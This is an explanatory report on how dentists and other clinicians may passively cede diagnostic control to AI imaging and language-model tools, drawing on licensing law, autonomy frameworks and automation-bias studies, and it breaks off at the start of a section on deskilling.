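# Can clinicians and dental practices passively cede control to AI, and how can professions keep control of automated tools?

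## What does it mean for a clinician to control an automated tool?

Dentists and doctors now use software for part of their diagnostic work. A dental practice can subscribe to a program that outlines suspected decay on an X-ray while the patient is still in the chair, and hospitals run similar programs on chest X-rays and scans. Most of these products are decision support, which means they advise a professional who formally makes the decision. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a professional reviewing it first.

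Dentistry is a useful case because many dentists work in small practices, read their own X-rays, and then carry out and bill for the treatment that the reading suggests, often with no second reader. The dentist formally makes the decision, but it may actually come from the tool, whoever configured it, or an insurer's reviewer, and control may shift to them gradually without anyone choosing to hand it over. To judge whether that happens, we first need to know what the dentist would be losing.

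### Professional judgement and the licence

Professional judgement is what a trained person adds when a rule or a test result does not settle the case. A faint shadow between two molars might be early decay, decay that stopped years ago, or an effect of the X-ray's angle. Whether to drill depends on the patient's history of decay, their diet, how likely they are to return for a check, and what the dentist sees and feels in the mouth. The British Dental Association (BDA) tells its members in *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in dental practice* that no algorithm can replicate judgement built on training and experience. That is a strong claim from a body that represents dentists. It is harder to dispute the BDA's other point, that convincing advice often leaves out the individual patient's circumstances, since a program that receives only an image has no information about them.

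The legal reason for reserving such decisions goes back at least to 1889, when the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dent v. West Virginia* upheld a $50 fine on a man who had practised medicine for six years with a diploma the state's board of health did not accept. Justice Field reasoned that anyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill", so patients have to rely on the licence. He added that states may demand new knowledge of practitioners as medicine advances, which seems to cover knowledge of new tools. An Arkansas court opinion applies similar reasoning to dentists, since an unskilled dentist may injure a patient.

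Modern statutes are more specific about which acts they reserve. In Canada, Ontario's *Dentistry Act, 1991* (1991) defines dentistry to include diagnosis, and lists communicating a diagnosis among the acts that a registered dentist may perform. The companion law, Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* (1991), restricts a set of "controlled acts" and has a separate section on delegating them, so delegating a reserved act is already a recognised legal step. In Britain, the General Dental Council (GDC) sets boundaries for seven professional titles and expects dental professionals to use judgement within them. In its revised guidance, the GDC (2025) reminded them that holding a title does not automatically mean they can or should do everything within its scope.

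Licensing depends on the licensed person making the decisions. A state vouches for a dentist's skill when it grants a licence. If someone or something else makes the decision, the patient is relying on an assurance about the wrong party.

### Control as four abilities

In this report, controlling a tool means being able in practice to notice when it is wrong, overrule it, change how it is used and stop using it.

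A dentist has to notice a tool's mistake before doing anything about it, and one who looks only where the software has drawn a box can't find the decay it missed. To overrule the tool, the dentist must be able to remove its mark from the chart and from the screen the patient is looking at, not just disagree privately. Reconfiguring the tool means changing how it is used, such as by switching off a type of finding or having the marks appear only after the dentist has read the image. To stop using the tool, the practice must be able to cancel the software and carry on, which requires dentists who can still read X-rays unaided. They could lose that ability through deskilling, the loss of a skill because a tool usually does the work.

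The EU's AI Act contains a similar list. Its human-oversight rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, decide against using it in a given situation, and halt it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, over other evidence. The list does not include reconfiguring the system, which matters because a dentist who can reject marks but cannot change the settings will keep rejecting the same kind of false mark at every appointment. These duties do not yet apply to AI embedded as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 August 2028 for such products, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and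 Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the postponement is in force.

A clinician can have some of these abilities and lack others. For example, in a practice run by a dental service organisation (a company that handles the business side of many practices), a dentist may be free to overrule any mark the tool makes but have no say over its settings.

### Delegation, passive ceding and removal

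Delegation is handing a task to a tool by an explicit decision that has limits and can be reversed. For example, a practice might decide that software will log the existing crowns and fillings on new patients' X-rays. The practice keeps control of the task by having a hygienist check one chart in twenty and by going back to charting by hand if the errors exceed an agreed number.

Passive ceding means losing control of decisions through habit, defaults or pressure, without anyone deciding to hand them over. For example, a dentist might start out reading every X-ray before looking at the software's marks. But the program opens with the marks already showing, and on busy days it is quicker to go straight to them. The dentist's habits gradually change, and a year later they examine little beyond the areas the software has marked.

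When an outside party removes a clinician's control, the case differs from the others because someone other than the clinician decided on it. The insurer Anthem's *We're adding augmented intelligence to improve dental claim processing* describes software that matches X-rays and dentists' notes against plan benefits and guidelines. If a plan then refuses to pay for a crown and the patient cannot afford one, the dentist's decision to place it has no effect, even if it was sound.

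One way to tell these apart is to ask who made the decision, when, within what limits, and how to undo it. A practice can answer these questions if it delegated the decision, but not if it ceded control passively. If an outside party removed the decision, the questions can be answered, but someone other than the practice decided. A case can also change from one kind to another. If the practice in the charting example stops doing its checks after six quiet months, its delegation has become passive ceding, even though the software is the same. Patients may be no worse off, since the tool may be doing the job well, but without the checks no one can tell whether it is.

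### How a dental imaging tool works

A bitewing is an X-ray taken while the patient bites on a small tab, so that the image shows the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth and the edge of the bone between them. Decayed areas of a tooth have lost mineral and let more of the beam through, so they appear as darker patches.

The FDA (2023), the US regulator of medical devices, published a summary of one such tool, Overjet Caries Assist, when it cleared a new version for sale. The practice's system sends the image to Overjet, where a preprocessing module resizes it and classifies it as a bitewing, a periapical (an X-ray that shows the tooth down to the root tip) or something else. The software processes only the first two types. Another module identifies which teeth are present and maps each one's pixels. Three neural networks then work together to outline suspected decay. The software overlays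 these outlines on the tooth maps to assign each lesion to a tooth, then draws the lesions on the original image. The dentist can filter, hide, edit or add marks.

The networks learn from examples. In supervised deep learning, developers supply images with the right answers, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output resembles those answers. The FDA (2023) summary for a rival product, Videa Dental Assist, lists this method. Some tools also measure bone. Smile Dx, for example, helps dentists assess bone levels as well as find decay. The FDA cleared it in May 2025, according to Innolitics' *K242437*.

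A network of this kind typically scores each suspicious patch and marks on the screen only those that score above a threshold. A patch that scores 0.6 gets a mark if the threshold is 0.5, but if the threshold is 0.7, the dentist never learns that the software detected anything there. Raising the threshold tends to produce fewer false marks but miss more disease. This tradeoff is described by sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader or tool identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it leaves unmarked.

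Suppose a tool checks 100 tooth surfaces, of which 10 are decayed and 90 are sound. It marks 8 of the decayed surfaces, so its sensitivity is 80%, and leaves 81 of the sound ones unmarked, so its specificity is 90%. The dentist sees 17 marks, 9 of them wrong, and 2 decayed surfaces have no mark. With a lower threshold, the tool might mark 9 of the decayed surfaces and 18 of the sound ones. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, specificity would fall to 80%, and two-thirds of the marks would be wrong.

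In Overjet's own tests on bitewings, reported in the FDA summary, the tool had a sensitivity of 76.6% and a specificity of 99.1%. If 50 of 1,000 surfaces were decayed, it would find about 38 of them, miss 12 and make about 9 false marks. In a healthier group with only 10 decayed surfaces, it would find about 8 and still make about 9 false marks, so roughly half of its marks would be wrong. Perry, Zoukhri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Standard of Care in Dentistry*, cite a pooled analysis of 21 studies of decay between teeth with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%. At those rates, 1,000 surfaces with 50 decayed would produce 47 correct marks and about 85 false ones. The pooled studies differ in design, so these figures can't be used to rank products, but they show how much a dentist's daily work depends on the balance someone has set between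 missed decay and false marks.

Two cautions apply to such figures. Overjet measured its software against labels agreed by three dentists, with a radiologist settling disputes, so "truly diseased" here means that experts judged that the image showed disease. Perry and colleagues also point out that FDA clearance is not independent validation, and that manufacturers sponsored most of the published performance evidence on cleared dental products.

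The software may also leave an area unmarked because of its own limits, whether or not disease is present. Overjet trained its software not to predict decay where teeth overlap heavily, because false marks are likely there. Videa's tool marks possible disease at the root tip only for patients aged 22 or over, so a 20-year-old's X-ray gets no such mark even if it shows signs of disease. In both cases, the missing mark tells the dentist nothing about the tooth, and only a dentist who knows these limits can distinguish it from a clean result.

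### Six levels of autonomy

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) adapts the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The levels apply to each function of a product separately, so one implant system can be at L2 for planning and L3 for drilling.

| Level | What the software does | The clinician's part | Dental example |
|---|---|---|---|
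| L0 Human-controlled | Stores and displays | Does everything | Reading an X-ray unaided |
| L1 Assistive | Highlights or records, without recommending | Supervises continuously | Marks on X-rays, automated charting |
| L2 Advisory | Recommends a finding or plan | Approves before any action | Gum-disease assessment, orthodontic planning |
| L3 Conditional | Carries out a set task once started | Approves the plan, can interrupt | Robotic guidance for implants |
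| L4 High | Plans and runs work in several steps | Reviews at checkpoints | Prototype systems that plan and prepare aligners |
| L5 Full | Perceives, decides and acts in a narrow setting | None in real time | Hypothetical unattended screening unit |

Most automated tools dentists can buy are at L1 or L2, and implant robots reach L3. It is less clear where a bitewing tool belongs. Shujaat's table puts X-ray detection and annotation at L1, but the accompanying text lists decay detection under L2. The paper's tie-breaking rule, to choose the level with the most delegated execution, doesn't settle the question because neither level delegates any. The tool's role is itself ambiguous, since a box around a shadow can mean "look here" or "this is decay". L2 seems the better fit for a tool such as Videa's, which reports whether each finding is present or absent.

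Shujaat acknowledges that the framework is a proposal no one has yet validated. Its main dividing line is at L3, where software begins to act on the patient, which makes sense for safety engineering. But L2 may matter more for passive ceding of control, since, as Shujaat notes, the clinician keeps authority there while the software's influence on the clinician's thinking grows. The checklist for assigning levels covers whether a clinician must approve the output, but doesn't distinguish a careful review from a reflexive click.

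### Who signs, and whose judgement decides

Economists have a model of this gap. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but has to spend effort to learn enough to do so. The superior's expected payoff is

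E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Here E is the probability that the superior becomes informed. If she does, she picks her best option and gains B. If she doesn't, she relies on the subordinate, who is informed with probability e. When he is informed, she accepts his proposal and gains αB, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his preferred option serves her. The last term is the disutility of her effort. The subordinate never has formal authority, but he has real authority in a share (1 − E)·e of all cases.

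If the dentist is the superior and the subordinate is a tool that always offers an answer, e is 1. When the dentist studies 80% of the X-rays independently, the tool's output settles the other 20%. If a full waiting room cuts independent reading to 30%, the tool's output settles 70%. The dentist's name is on every chart in both cases. The fit is not perfect, since Aghion and Tirole had in mind human employees with careers and preferences, which software lacks. But someone chose the tool's threshold, and if that person gains when dentists treat more teeth, α still falls below 1.

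The model also explains why rubber-stamping isn't necessarily due to laziness. A superior who has not looked into a decision does better to accept her subordinate's proposal than to guess. Any failure came earlier, when she had no time to look into it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates.

Overjet's tests for the FDA give a rough measure of how much software's marks can change a dentist's reading. Fourteen dentists read 330 bitewings, seeing each image once with the marks and once without, four weeks apart. Their sensitivity was 64.6% without the marks and 78.5% with them, while specificity fell from 99.0% to 98.6%. The marks improved the readings on the whole, but they show that software can influence dentists' judgment even though the dentists still hold the licences.

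### How many dentists use AI, and for what

The best recent figures for the United States come from the American Dental Association (ADA) Health Policy Institute's *Dentists Use AI to Make Appointments More Efficient* (2026), in which 43.3% of dentists reported using AI for at least one task and another 26.4% planned to. The sample was 552 dentists in private practice, according to Dental Tribune's *Dentists turn to AI but hold back on treatment recommendations*. Becker's *30% of dentists plan to never use AI* reported from the same survey that about 30% do not use AI and never plan to. Perry and colleagues put adoption lower, at about 35%, while the ADA's researchers acknowledge that other studies have found higher rates.

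Much of the use is administrative. Some 13.6% of respondents use AI to verify insurance, 10.7% for social media, and 10.1% each for business analytics and the front desk. Errors in these tasks can waste money and frustrate people, but they rarely cause clinical harm. Regulators make a similar distinction. British guidance described in *AI scribes guidance*, a news item on a dental trade site, exempts software from the rules for medical devices if it only transcribes or summarises consultations for a clinician to review.

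The most common single use, however, is imaging and diagnostics, at 22.8% of dentists. Fewer than 5% use AI for treatment recommendations, and 82.6% have no plans to. Finding decay is also a clinical decision, and treatment often follows from it, so the ADA's researchers are a little generous when they take these figures to mean that dentists draw the line at clinical decision making. In addition, 13.2% use AI to explain findings to patients, so the people who have to consent to treatment also see the software's marks.

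Some respondents were clearly checking AI output. One wrote that X-rays "still need to be reviewed without it anyway, as it makes mistakes." Another had tried AI on X-rays, judged it about 30% accurate, and concluded it needed more time.

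## Do clinicians follow AI advice when it is wrong?

The main safeguard in decision support is a professional who looks at the same image and catches the tool's errors, as some dentists in the ADA's survey try to do. Researchers have tested this safeguard by comparing clinicians' decisions with and without a tool, or with right and wrong advice. Clinicians catch many errors, but they also give up correct judgements of their own to agree with the software, and they seem especially poor at noticing disease that it has left unmarked.

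### Wrong marks and missing marks

Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which people act on wrong output, and omission errors, in which they miss something the software didn't flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, notes that researchers first described the bias in aviation. A dentist makes a commission error by filling a sound tooth because the software drew a box on it, and an omission error by passing over real decay because there was no box. Omission errors leave less of a trace. A wrong box stays on the image, where a colleague or the patient can question it, but a lesion that neither the software nor the dentist marked never appears in the chart.

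The clearer sign of automation bias is a negative consultation, in which a clinician is right before seeing the advice and wrong afterwards. A wrong answer after wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias on its own, because the clinician might have made the same mistake unaided. The over-reliance rate is how often a person accepts wrong advice, and the under-reliance rate is how often a person rejects correct advice. We need both rates, because a dentist who ignored the software altogether would have an over-reliance rate of zero.

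AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. If the software is nearly always right, clinicians get little practice at spotting its errors.

### The Amsterdam caries study

*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most informative dental experiment. Six final-year dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists read 25 bitewings showing 369 tooth surfaces that face a neighbouring tooth. For each surface, they recorded how deep any decay went and how sure they were. At least four weeks later, they read the same images in a different order, this time with marks from dentalXrai Pro, a commercial product.

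Three experienced radiologists had already agreed on the reference answers, judging 217 surfaces sound and 152 decayed. The decay was confined to the enamel in 96 surfaces, reached the outer dentine beneath it in 52, and went deeper in 4.

| Readers | Sensitivity unaided | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity unaided | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
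| General dentists | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Dental radiologists | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Software alone | – | 0.55 | – | 0.99 |

Both experienced groups found less decay with the software than without it. An average general dentist found about 109 of the 152 lesions unaided and 97 with the software's marks, but false alarms on the 217 sound surfaces fell from about 17 to 6 or 7. The radiologists also missed about 12 more lesions each with the software, and raised 6 or 7 fewer false alarms.

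These shifts were all toward the software's own performance. On its own, the software found only about 84 of the 152 lesions, but it wrongly marked just 2 sound surfaces. The general dentists moved almost halfway from their original sensitivity to the software's, and the radiologists moved about a third of the way. The students, who started close to the software's sensitivity, hardly changed. The general dentists also became more alike. The 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity, which the researchers based on differences between individual readers, narrowed from 0.59–0.83 to 0.58–0.68.

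Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which early information pulls later judgement towards it. They suggest that readers came to trust that surfaces the software left unmarked were sound, and looked less hard for faint early decay there.

Readers also felt surer with the software, including when they were wrong. Every group was more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones without the software, but among students and general dentists that gap shrank when they used it. Radiologists kept a clearer gap. This matters for control because doubt prompts a dentist to look again or take another image. If the software raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike, doubt becomes a less useful warning of mistakes.

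When the researchers scored how close each reading came to the reference stage, only the students improved significantly with the software. The general dentists improved slightly and the radiologists declined slightly, but neither change was statistically significant, so these results do not show that the software made the dentists worse overall. Missed lesions and false alarms also have different consequences. The expert panel would have monitored 87 of the 96 enamel lesions and filled only 2, so missing one usually means missing a reason for a follow-up, while a false alarm might lead to an unnecessary filling. Which balance of errors is better for patients depends partly on the tool's threshold and on what the practice does when the software marks a possible lesion.

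The study also had only six readers in each group. The researchers estimated its statistical power at 0.40 for general dentists and 0.70 for radiologists, so it could easily have missed a real change in accuracy. The intervals for sensitivity overlap. All the readers had ties to one dental school, and the reference answers were expert opinions about images, as in Overjet's tests.

A bigger concern is that everyone read unaided first and with the software second. A reader who had become more reluctant to report decay by the second session would show the same fall in sensitivity and rise in specificity. If that were the whole explanation, though, the students' sensitivity should have fallen too. The software's influence looks like the better explanation, but an experiment that randomised the order of the sessions would settle the question.

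Results with other products also fit the idea that readers' judgements move towards those of their tool. In Overjet's tests for the FDA, the software's marks raised dentists' sensitivity to roughly the software's level. *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection* summarises a study of enamel decay by Devlin and colleagues, in which dentists using AI had a sensitivity of 75.8%, against 44.3% without it, but a specificity of 85.4%, against 96.3%. So one product may lead a dentist to find more decay and raise more false alarms, while another may have the opposite effect. In either case, the dentist's standard for what counts as decay has changed, perhaps without the dentist noticing.

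### Cancers the software missed

A breast screening study tested omission errors more directly. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms (breast X-rays) while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool, which outlined suspicious areas and scored each out of 100. The researchers had deliberately picked a set in which the tool missed 14 cancers and put false marks on 14 normal cases.

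The readers were experienced specialists. In the first round, without the AI, their median sensitivity for the cancers that the tool missed was 71% (about 10 of 14). In the second round, with the AI, it fell to 39% (about 5 or 6 of 14).

Readers cleared more healthy women when they could see the tool's false marks than when they read unaided. Specificity on these wrongly marked normal cases rose from 21% to 39%. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers flagged a normal mammogram when they read it unaided, but only two did after the tool had put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Low scores like these may have reassured readers.

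One explanation for the difference is that specialists can examine and reject a false mark but have no reason to look harder when a mark is missing. The eye-tracking data support this only in part. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on points in the image 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, a drop of about 6%. This is far smaller than the fall in sensitivity, so the readers had not simply stopped searching. Some probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless, perhaps because the tool had not marked it.

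Here too, the aided round came second and readers called fewer cases abnormal in it, so a general shift towards caution could account for some of the result. But Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that viewing behaviour changed only on cases where the tool was wrong, which is hard to explain by a general shift. This was a pilot study with only ten readers. Steering a reader's attention can also help when the marks are in the right places. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a 2025 eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues in which AI helped radiologists spend more of their attention on suspicious areas and detect more cancers.

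### Planted errors and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) is the best-known experiment on commission errors. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. They believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

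Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones, who still misgraded more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

These figures overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice rather than with no advice. Part of the gap comes from correct advice helping readers who would otherwise have erred. The experiment does show that experience gives some protection. Later studies also find this effect, but their estimates of its size vary.

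*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers, found that false AI marks on brain scans strongly affected inexperienced readers. They rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar split among 20 radiology residents in October 2026. The residents read written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Junior residents, those in their first three years, chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong.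 Advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3%. Advanced residents' median confidence in the estimate fell from 5 out of 5 when it was correct to 1 when it was wrong, while junior residents' fell from 4 to 3. The advanced residents had noticed the errors, which is the first of the four abilities that make up control.

In *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making* (2022), Glick, Clayton and colleagues asked 41 dental students whether bone had been lost between the roots of five molars. The AI had labelled four of the molars correctly and one wrongly. Students who saw its labels differed significantly from the others only on the wrongly labelled molar, where they tended to agree with the AI.

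Experienced clinicians may need watching as well as novices. Most of the studies in which they resisted wrong advice involved a visible wrong mark or number. In the two experiments where the tool left disease unmarked, the Amsterdam radiologists and the NHS screening readers found less of it. Expertise may protect better against bad advice than against missing advice, though no study here has compared the two directly in the same experts with the order randomised.

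### Language models and trained doctors

A box drawn on an X-ray is a narrow suggestion, whereas a language model can produce a whole diagnosis, with reasons, in fluent prose. Checking that diagnosis may take a clinician as much thought as making it.

One obvious remedy is to teach doctors about AI's weaknesses. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol,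 *Trust or Verify?*, specified errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted the model. If the scores average all six cases and performance on the three unaltered cases was unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the 14-point difference.

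The trial cannot show whether the training helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. But the trial does show that such a course is not enough by itself.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) used the same design with a newer model. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Those who also saw a rating of how likely each recommendation was to be accurate scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. At least some of the physicians could evidently do better on the same cases when prompted to doubt the advice.

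Explanations are a less reliable way to prompt clinicians to question AI advice. In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI, and the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. When the AI's reasoning was also explained, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, according to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

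Showing clinicians an AI's sources may even make the problem worse. In August 2026, Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using a model that made its own mistakes. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the model's answer with the guideline or textbook passages it had drawn on, judged whether the passages supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

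With the model's help, physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. The model's answers led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers, while 23 right answers became wrong. Physicians abandoned their own answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and the model wrong, an over-reliance rate of about 35%. They made the opposite mistake about as often, failing to adopt the model's answer in 61 of the 171 decisions (36%) where they had been wrong and the model right.

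Physicians gave up their own correct answer much more often when they thought a cited passage supported the model's wrong one. They kept their answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no passage supported the model. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without establishing the answer. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomise the citations, so the harder questions may have had both more convincing passages and less certain physicians. Still, the result casts doubt on the common view that doctors can safely rely on a model as long as it shows its sources.

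It probably also matters whether clinicians see the AI's answer before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its answer first. Chanda and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing the AI's answer, so their over-reliance rate may be lower than it would be in a clinic where that answer is already on the screen.

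### How often real tools are wrong

The strongest objection to the planted-error experiments is that real tools are wrong less often. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions in 30% of the test cases, and the language-model trials planted errors in half of theirs. Sánchez accepts that the mammography experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't think it can be used to estimate the size of the effect in routine screening. A high error rate could bias the result in either direction, because it gives clinicians more chances to be misled but also more chances to become suspicious.

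The results were much less worrying in a trial with natural error rates. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). The final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of those 120 cases, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong in agreement with the AI, while 477 diagnoses across the whole trial changed from wrong to right.

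The same figures show that pathologists finished with the correct diagnosis in 26 of the 120 cases, so they can have been right beforehand in at most 39. If they switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis in 12 of those 39, the over-reliance rate was at least 31%, close to the 35% among the dermatology physicians. Pathologists who were right at first may therefore have been about as easy to mislead as the physicians in the smaller experiments, but there was little harm because the AI was seldom wrong.

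Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, and counted automation bias when an expert gave up a correct first estimate for inaccurate AI advice. The rate was about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in an earlier review, although such rates depend on the denominator used. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

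For numerical estimates like these, researchers often measure influence as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI shows 60% and the final answer is 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Giving advice that much weight is sensible when it comes from an equally good colleague, but it becomes a problem when the advice is clearly wrong.

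Whether following a tool does more harm than good therefore depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the person using it. In the dermatology study, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 64% of the time, and physicians who had been right adopted incorrect advice 35% of the time. At those rates, following the model would do net harm only if cases where the model was wrong and the physician right were almost twice as common as cases where the model was right and the physician wrong. The ratio is far lower when a strong model advises a less accurate doctor.

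The objection about unrealistic error rates carries less weight in dentistry than in lung pathology, because dental tools that look for early decay come closer to those rates. The Amsterdam software missed 45% of the lesions, more than the dentists or the radiologists missed unaided, and these were real errors rather than planted ones. The images were unusually hard because the researchers had chosen them mostly for early lesions, but other products also make frequent errors. *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs* tested another product, Diagnocat, on 1,540 surfaces and found a sensitivity of 73.1%. Of the marks Diagnocat made, 64.7% were correct, so about one in three was a false alarm.

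### Wrong advice from a colleague

Doctors also follow bad advice from other doctors, which may account for much of what the experiments detect. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

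Wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy in both groups of physicians, and labelling it as coming from an AI made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, yet followed it about as often. So a dentist who says they are sceptical of AI may still rely on it, and asking staff whether they trust the software is a poor way to measure reliance. But a follow-up with only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found higher accuracy when the advice was labelled as AI, so the stated source may matter in some settings.

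Software can still do harm even if people are as easily misled by colleagues, in which case "automation bias" may partly describe a general tendency to follow bad advice. Gaube and colleagues observe that physicians usually ask a colleague after they have looked at the case themselves, whereas an automated system can present its answer before they start. A dentist might consult a colleague about one difficult X-ray a week but see the software's marks on every X-ray. Any type of error the software makes consistently can also affect every practice that uses it, not just the few people who would ask a particular colleague.

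Individuals in the same experiment varied widely. Of the radiologists, 28% followed the wrong advice both times and another 28% rejected it both times. Among the other physicians, 42% followed it both times and 17% never did. Two cases are too few to sort people into types, and nothing the researchers measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Without testing its dentists, a practice currently has no good way to tell which of them will catch the software's mistakes.

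### From single sessions to daily work

All of this evidence comes from people reading test cases, usually in one or two sittings and with no patient waiting. Clinicians could be less careful than usual because their answers will not affect anyone, or more careful because researchers are watching.

Evidence from live care is thinner and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial from January 2026, tested whether specialists with a chatbot's help were copying its assessments. Researchers tried to distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, because an average over all notes would hide a few bad decisions.

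Average results with AI can also be very good in practice. According to Sánchez, the large Swedish mammography trial found more cancers with AI support than without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 showing that clinicians using language models tend to outperform clinicians working alone, though results vary widely between studies. Sánchez warns, however, that researchers usually design trials to detect benefit and seldom make them large enough to detect harm, so the lack of strong evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

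On the evidence so far, individual clinicians, including experienced ones, sometimes drop a correct judgement because a tool's output contradicts it, and probably overlook some disease because a tool has not marked it. Researchers have not established how often this happens in ordinary dental appointments, whether it grows over months of use, or how many patients it harms. A clinician can also be misled on a reading without having lost control. The Amsterdam dentists found about 109 lesions without the software and, only weeks later, 97 with it, so in the second session they presumably still had the skill but were not fully using it. The study did not include a third reading, with the software off, to check whether they could still find the other 12 or so.

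## Do clinicians lose skills when AI does part of the work?

A third reading without the software would have tested for deskilling in the Amsterdam study. Researchers have made that kind of comparison in colonoscopy, where clinics routinely record what each doctor finds. The first result was alarming, but later ones have been less so. It is still unclear whether the doctors in the first study lost any ability or just looked less carefully for a while.

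### Why oversight depends on skill

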